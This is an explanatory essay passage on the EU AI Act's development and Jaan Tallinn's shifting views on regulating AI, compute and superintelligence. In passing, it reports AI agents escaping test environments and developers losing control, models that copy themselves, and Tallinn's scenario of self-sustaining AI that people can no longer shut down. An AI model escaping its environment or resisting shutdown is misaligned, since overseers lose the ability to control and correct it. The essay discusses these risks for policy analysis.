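The Commission decided in 2019 to regulate AI, according to Gabriele Mazzini, the official who drafted the AI Act. In Brighteye VC's *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, he recalls that the first step was a White Paper in February 2020, which the Commission used to start a debate and gather opinions. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024.

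### What lawmakers took from the group

In the White Paper, the Commission took up the seven requirements in the Ethics Guidelines and proposed turning several of them into legal duties for high-risk uses of AI. The AI Act, which cites the Guidelines in its preamble, does this. A company that sells software for sorting job applications, for example, will have to keep records, test the software for accuracy and robustness, and make sure a person can oversee it.

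The Act also restored some red lines by banning social scoring, on which the group had hedged in its first draft, and some kinds of manipulation. It does not apply to military AI, so it does not cover autonomous weapons.

The 2021 proposal had no rules aimed at AGI or general-purpose models. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, explain that the Act follows Europe's product safety regime and sorts AI systems into tiers of risk. Sorting by risk works well for a product with a known purpose, but people could use an AGI for almost anything, so it has no obvious tier.

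ChatGPT raised a milder version of the same problem in November 2022, because people used one model for homework, programming and medical questions. It almost derailed the law, according to Haber's *I advised the EU on its landmark AI Act* (2024). France, Germany and Italy tried in November 2023 to replace binding rules with codes of conduct, but lawmakers eventually added rules for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and be built into many products.

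The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer must test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. The preamble's examples of systemic risk include models that are hard to keep aligned with human intent and models that copy themselves or train other models.

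The last example is close to the footnote on self-improving AGI that the expert group published in December 2018 and then cut. There is no evidence that lawmakers took it from the footnote, and many researchers were discussing the idea by 2023.

The threshold also resembles Tallinn's 2019 suggestion that governments prepare to regulate compute, though he was thinking of restrictions on compute itself. A company that crosses the EU's threshold takes on extra duties but can keep training. A closer precedent is the US executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations.

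### FLI's work in Brussels

Before ChatGPT came out, FLI was already urging EU lawmakers to cover general-purpose systems in the AI Act. They eventually did, but it is hard to tell how much FLI contributed, since legislators had by then seen from ChatGPT what such a system could do. Risto Uuk, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, lists FLI's two priorities in Europe as promoting beneficial AI and regulating lethal autonomous weapons, though the AI Act could help only with the first.

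FLI defended the Act once it was law. While experts were drafting a code of practice for general-purpose models, Uuk, who heads FLI's European policy work, and Sten Tamkivi, an investor and early Skype executive, wrote *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards* (2025). They pointed out that only about ten companies in the world built models powerful enough for the safety requirements to apply, and that all of them could afford to comply. Start-ups had other problems, such as the time and money needed to found a company in some countries. Founding one takes ten minutes and about €200 in Estonia, but in Belgium it can take weeks and starts with over €1,000 in notary fees.

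They particularly wanted to keep outside testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. They cited a survey in which 62 to 87 per cent of experts agreed that such testing reduces systemic risks. FLI researchers had helped to conduct the survey, so it is not independent support. Their argument about cost is convincing, but it does not show that a test would catch a model that could evade human control.

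These are FLI's positions, and Tallinn's demands go further. Uuk and Tamkivi assumed that companies would keep building more powerful models and wanted outsiders to check the models, but by December 2026 Tallinn wanted companies to stop training them.

### The AI Act in late 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. By October it had sent requests for information to OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in an interview covered by InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026). She said that AI agents had got out of their test environments, that developers had lost control of their own systems, and that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly difficult to assess.

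In 2018 the expert group had called its long-term concerns speculative. Virkkunen was describing a loss of control that had already happened, though on a far smaller scale than Tallinn fears. She thought the risks were mainly in cybersecurity for now and could later include biological weapons.

Most of the duties that grew out of the Guidelines, by contrast, do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

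Another gap is that the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a product goes on sale. The Commission has also withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI. Jahangir (2026) discussed this with Uuk and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, after incidents involving AI agents raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing. The gap matters for Tallinn's argument because a system that improves itself could become dangerous inside a data centre, before anyone tries to sell it.

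### What Tallinn said from 2021 to 2026

On 21 April 2021, the day the Commission proposed the AI Act, the Future of Life Institute released a long interview with Tallinn, *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021). The host introduced him as a former adviser to Estonia's president but did not mention the expert group. Tallinn talked about why people fail to cooperate. He cited the repair of the ozone layer as a United Nations success and hoped that blockchains, which let strangers agree on a record without trusting anyone to keep it, might help with other problems.

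He also said that people training large AI models were not yet seeing diminishing returns from more compute. This worried him, because diminishing returns would have suggested that something fundamental was missing and that there was still time. In 2019 he had been undecided whether deep learning could lead to AGI. He now thought another long stall in AI research was unlikely, partly because AI had become profitable.

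In the same year, Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. He later said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* that he had mixed feelings about it. He welcomed a company that cared about safety, but said "this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed up the race. He did not take a board seat and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher who shared his worries.

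In March 2023 FLI published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, the best model OpenAI had released. Tallinn signed it, but Anthropic and the other labs he had funded did not. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company never signed petitions.

Tallinn told Semafor soon afterwards that "Plan A failed". He had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, hoping to "displace money that doesn't care" and steer AI towards safety. But people at the labs worried in private and avoided acting on their concerns in public. He still thought Anthropic was the most careful lab, but he wasn't sure anyone should be building what it was building. He now thought the best thing governments could do was cap the compute used to train new models.

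In its next big letter, in October 2025, FLI called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The expert group never drew a red line of this kind, which rules out a level of ability rather than a use.

Tallinn discussed both letters at the end of April 2026, in his third interview with Hsu for Manifold. He said that FLI had included the six-month deadline partly to make it obvious that a pause was feasible only if governments stepped in. A lab that slows down alone only drops out of the race. He recalled that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had once planned to build a comfortable lead and then use it to work on safety, but this became impossible once OpenAI, Anthropic and others caught up. Tallinn had helped to fund one of those companies, which was the danger he had seen in 2021.

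His main demand was now "no self-sustaining AI, please", by which he meant no AI that can maintain its own infrastructure and improve itself without people. He suggested imagining an AI company that replaces its employees with AI one by one, including finally its chief executive, and continues to operate. People could no longer simply shut it down, and he compared this to Covid-19, which kept spreading after governments tried to stop it. He estimated that the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and less than $1 billion on safety research, but admitted that this spending is hard to count.

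Tallinn described four players: the AI companies, the US government, the Chinese government and everyone else. He said the last group was "asleep at the wheel", even though it had most of the people and economic resources and could be formidable if it woke up. He didn't make an exception for the EU, although it had passed the world's first comprehensive AI law.

By December he was asking for a moratorium. In a BBC interview, he said he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people did not keep AI under control, and that no government had realised what was coming. Dina's *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (2026) reports that he wanted companies to stop using AI to build more capable AI, but said they could keep using existing models. He approved of the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. According to Daily Baltic's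 *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026), he added that people could use the time to take the next steps more carefully.

### Did the expert group change his mind?

| | 2019 | 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Governments should prepare to regulate it | Governments should cap it (2023); companies should stop training new models (2026) |
| Arrival of AGI | Median estimate in the 2040s | "Years, not decades" |
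| Governments | Useful if there is time, but hard to trust fully | Necessary for any pause, but unaware of the danger |
| Voluntary restraint | Possible where a lab's founders care about safety | Very difficult in a race, with Anthropic's delay of a model as the first serious exception |

Tallinn's position on compute has changed less than it seems. In 2019 he wanted to bring in the rules only once things had begun to get out of hand, and he now thinks they have. Faster AI progress is enough to explain this shift, and it fits the reasons he gives. He told Manifold that FLI called for the pause because GPT-4 and ChatGPT were "a big big deal" and society needed time to react.

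Tallinn lost faith in voluntary measures because the labs he had funded would not support a pause. FLI's influence on his views is harder to isolate. He says "we" when he talks about its letters, so he may have shaped its campaigns as much as they shaped him.

His view of governments has become harder to reconcile with his timeline. In 2019 he thought ten years would be too short to get governments up to speed. He now thinks there may be less time than that, yet he relies on them more than ever. Perhaps he has run out of alternatives. He told Manifold that people outside the United States had started asking him about Mythos, the model whose release Anthropic had delayed, so he may also have become more hopeful that governments can act quickly in an emergency.

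Tallinn proposed regulating compute in July 2019, after a year as a member of the expert group. That timing is the best argument that the group influenced his views, but he could easily have got the idea without attending its meetings in Brussels. CSER's researchers, to whom he was much closer than to most of the members, had suggested monitoring hardware in their comments on the group's draft.

Tallinn did not mention the expert group when Hsu asked about his strategy in April 2026, though the question gave him a good opportunity to. He said that he had begun by supporting a few small organisations, then helped to start CSER and FLI, and then spent some time talking to legislators, directly or through FLI. He judged the effort with legislators by its results in Washington, saying that it "hasn't gone far with this US administration", so he was now trying to create public demand for rules.

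Tallinn is not known to have said publicly, in English or Estonian, that the group influenced him, or to have given an opinion of the AI Act or its 2026 amendment. A biography for a 2020 talk, *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat*, lists the group among his past roles without comment. He could have learned something there that he has never mentioned, such as how hard it is for 52 people to agree. But the labs' behaviour and the speed of AI progress, both of which he cites, are enough to explain his later views.

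### Present harms and a large shareholding

Critics of FLI's 2023 letter thought it focused on the wrong dangers. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that it dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored harm that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. Semafor noted that Alondra Nelson, who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, wanted companies to be open about their data and models, and wanted the public to have a say before models were released.

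Tallinn replied in 2026 that people should say what they are actually worried about. He agreed that other problems needed attention, but said that solving them would not prevent extinction. This is a fair defence of speaking openly, though it doesn't answer the complaint that politicians have limited time.

The timing of the EU's AI Act supports that complaint only in part. Companies that build the most powerful models already have duties under the Act, while people whom hiring software treats unfairly must wait until at least December 2027 for the protections in the high-risk rules. But the Commission blamed missing standards for the delay, and there is no sign that concern about extinction caused it. The rules on powerful models also cover cyberattacks, which are a present harm.

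There are practical objections too. Semafor's reporter doubted that any regulation could work if dangerous AI might one day run on a laptop. Choosing what to limit is also difficult. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and Pachocki's counterpart there, argued in reply, according to Dina, that a limit on loss alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches skills such as coding, and that this might be riskier.

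An Anthropic co-founder also said that most of the company's 2026 models had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. A cap at that level, which was the reporting threshold in the 2023 US order, would have allowed most of them. Tallinn's moratorium needs no such threshold, but inspectors would still have to distinguish training from ordinary use, which he said in 2019 was hard.

Other critics suspect the motives of people with money in AI. The BBC noted that some see calls for regulation as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead, and others see dire predictions as hype. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, met the same suspicion when he put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10 per cent. Many people called it either a blunder or "fear marketing", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger had also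 said that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence, which a company would be unlikely to advertise.

Tallinn has partly conceded the critics' point. He told Manifold that many leaders of AI companies sincerely believe in the danger, but that admitting it also helps them recruit, because talented researchers take them more seriously.

Tallinn himself has a large financial stake in AI. The Estonian business newspaper Äripäev put his fortune at more than €10 billion in 2026, most of it in Anthropic shares. Its article *Jaan Tallinnal on potentsiaal jõuda maailma 100 rikkaima sekka. 2027. aastal* estimated that his fortune could reach €25–30 billion the following year.

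It is hard to say which policy would make Tallinn richer. If companies could keep selling existing models but not train new ones, Anthropic would not have to compete with better new models. But investors valued it at nearly $2 trillion, presumably because they expected it to keep improving its models, and a moratorium could wipe out much of that value. Tallinn had also suggested regulating compute two years before he invested in Anthropic. His shares are a better reason to be cautious about his praise for the company, which he calls more safety-conscious than its rivals. He told Manifold that he had no direct part in the decision to delay Mythos, and that individual shareholders had less and less say as the company grew.
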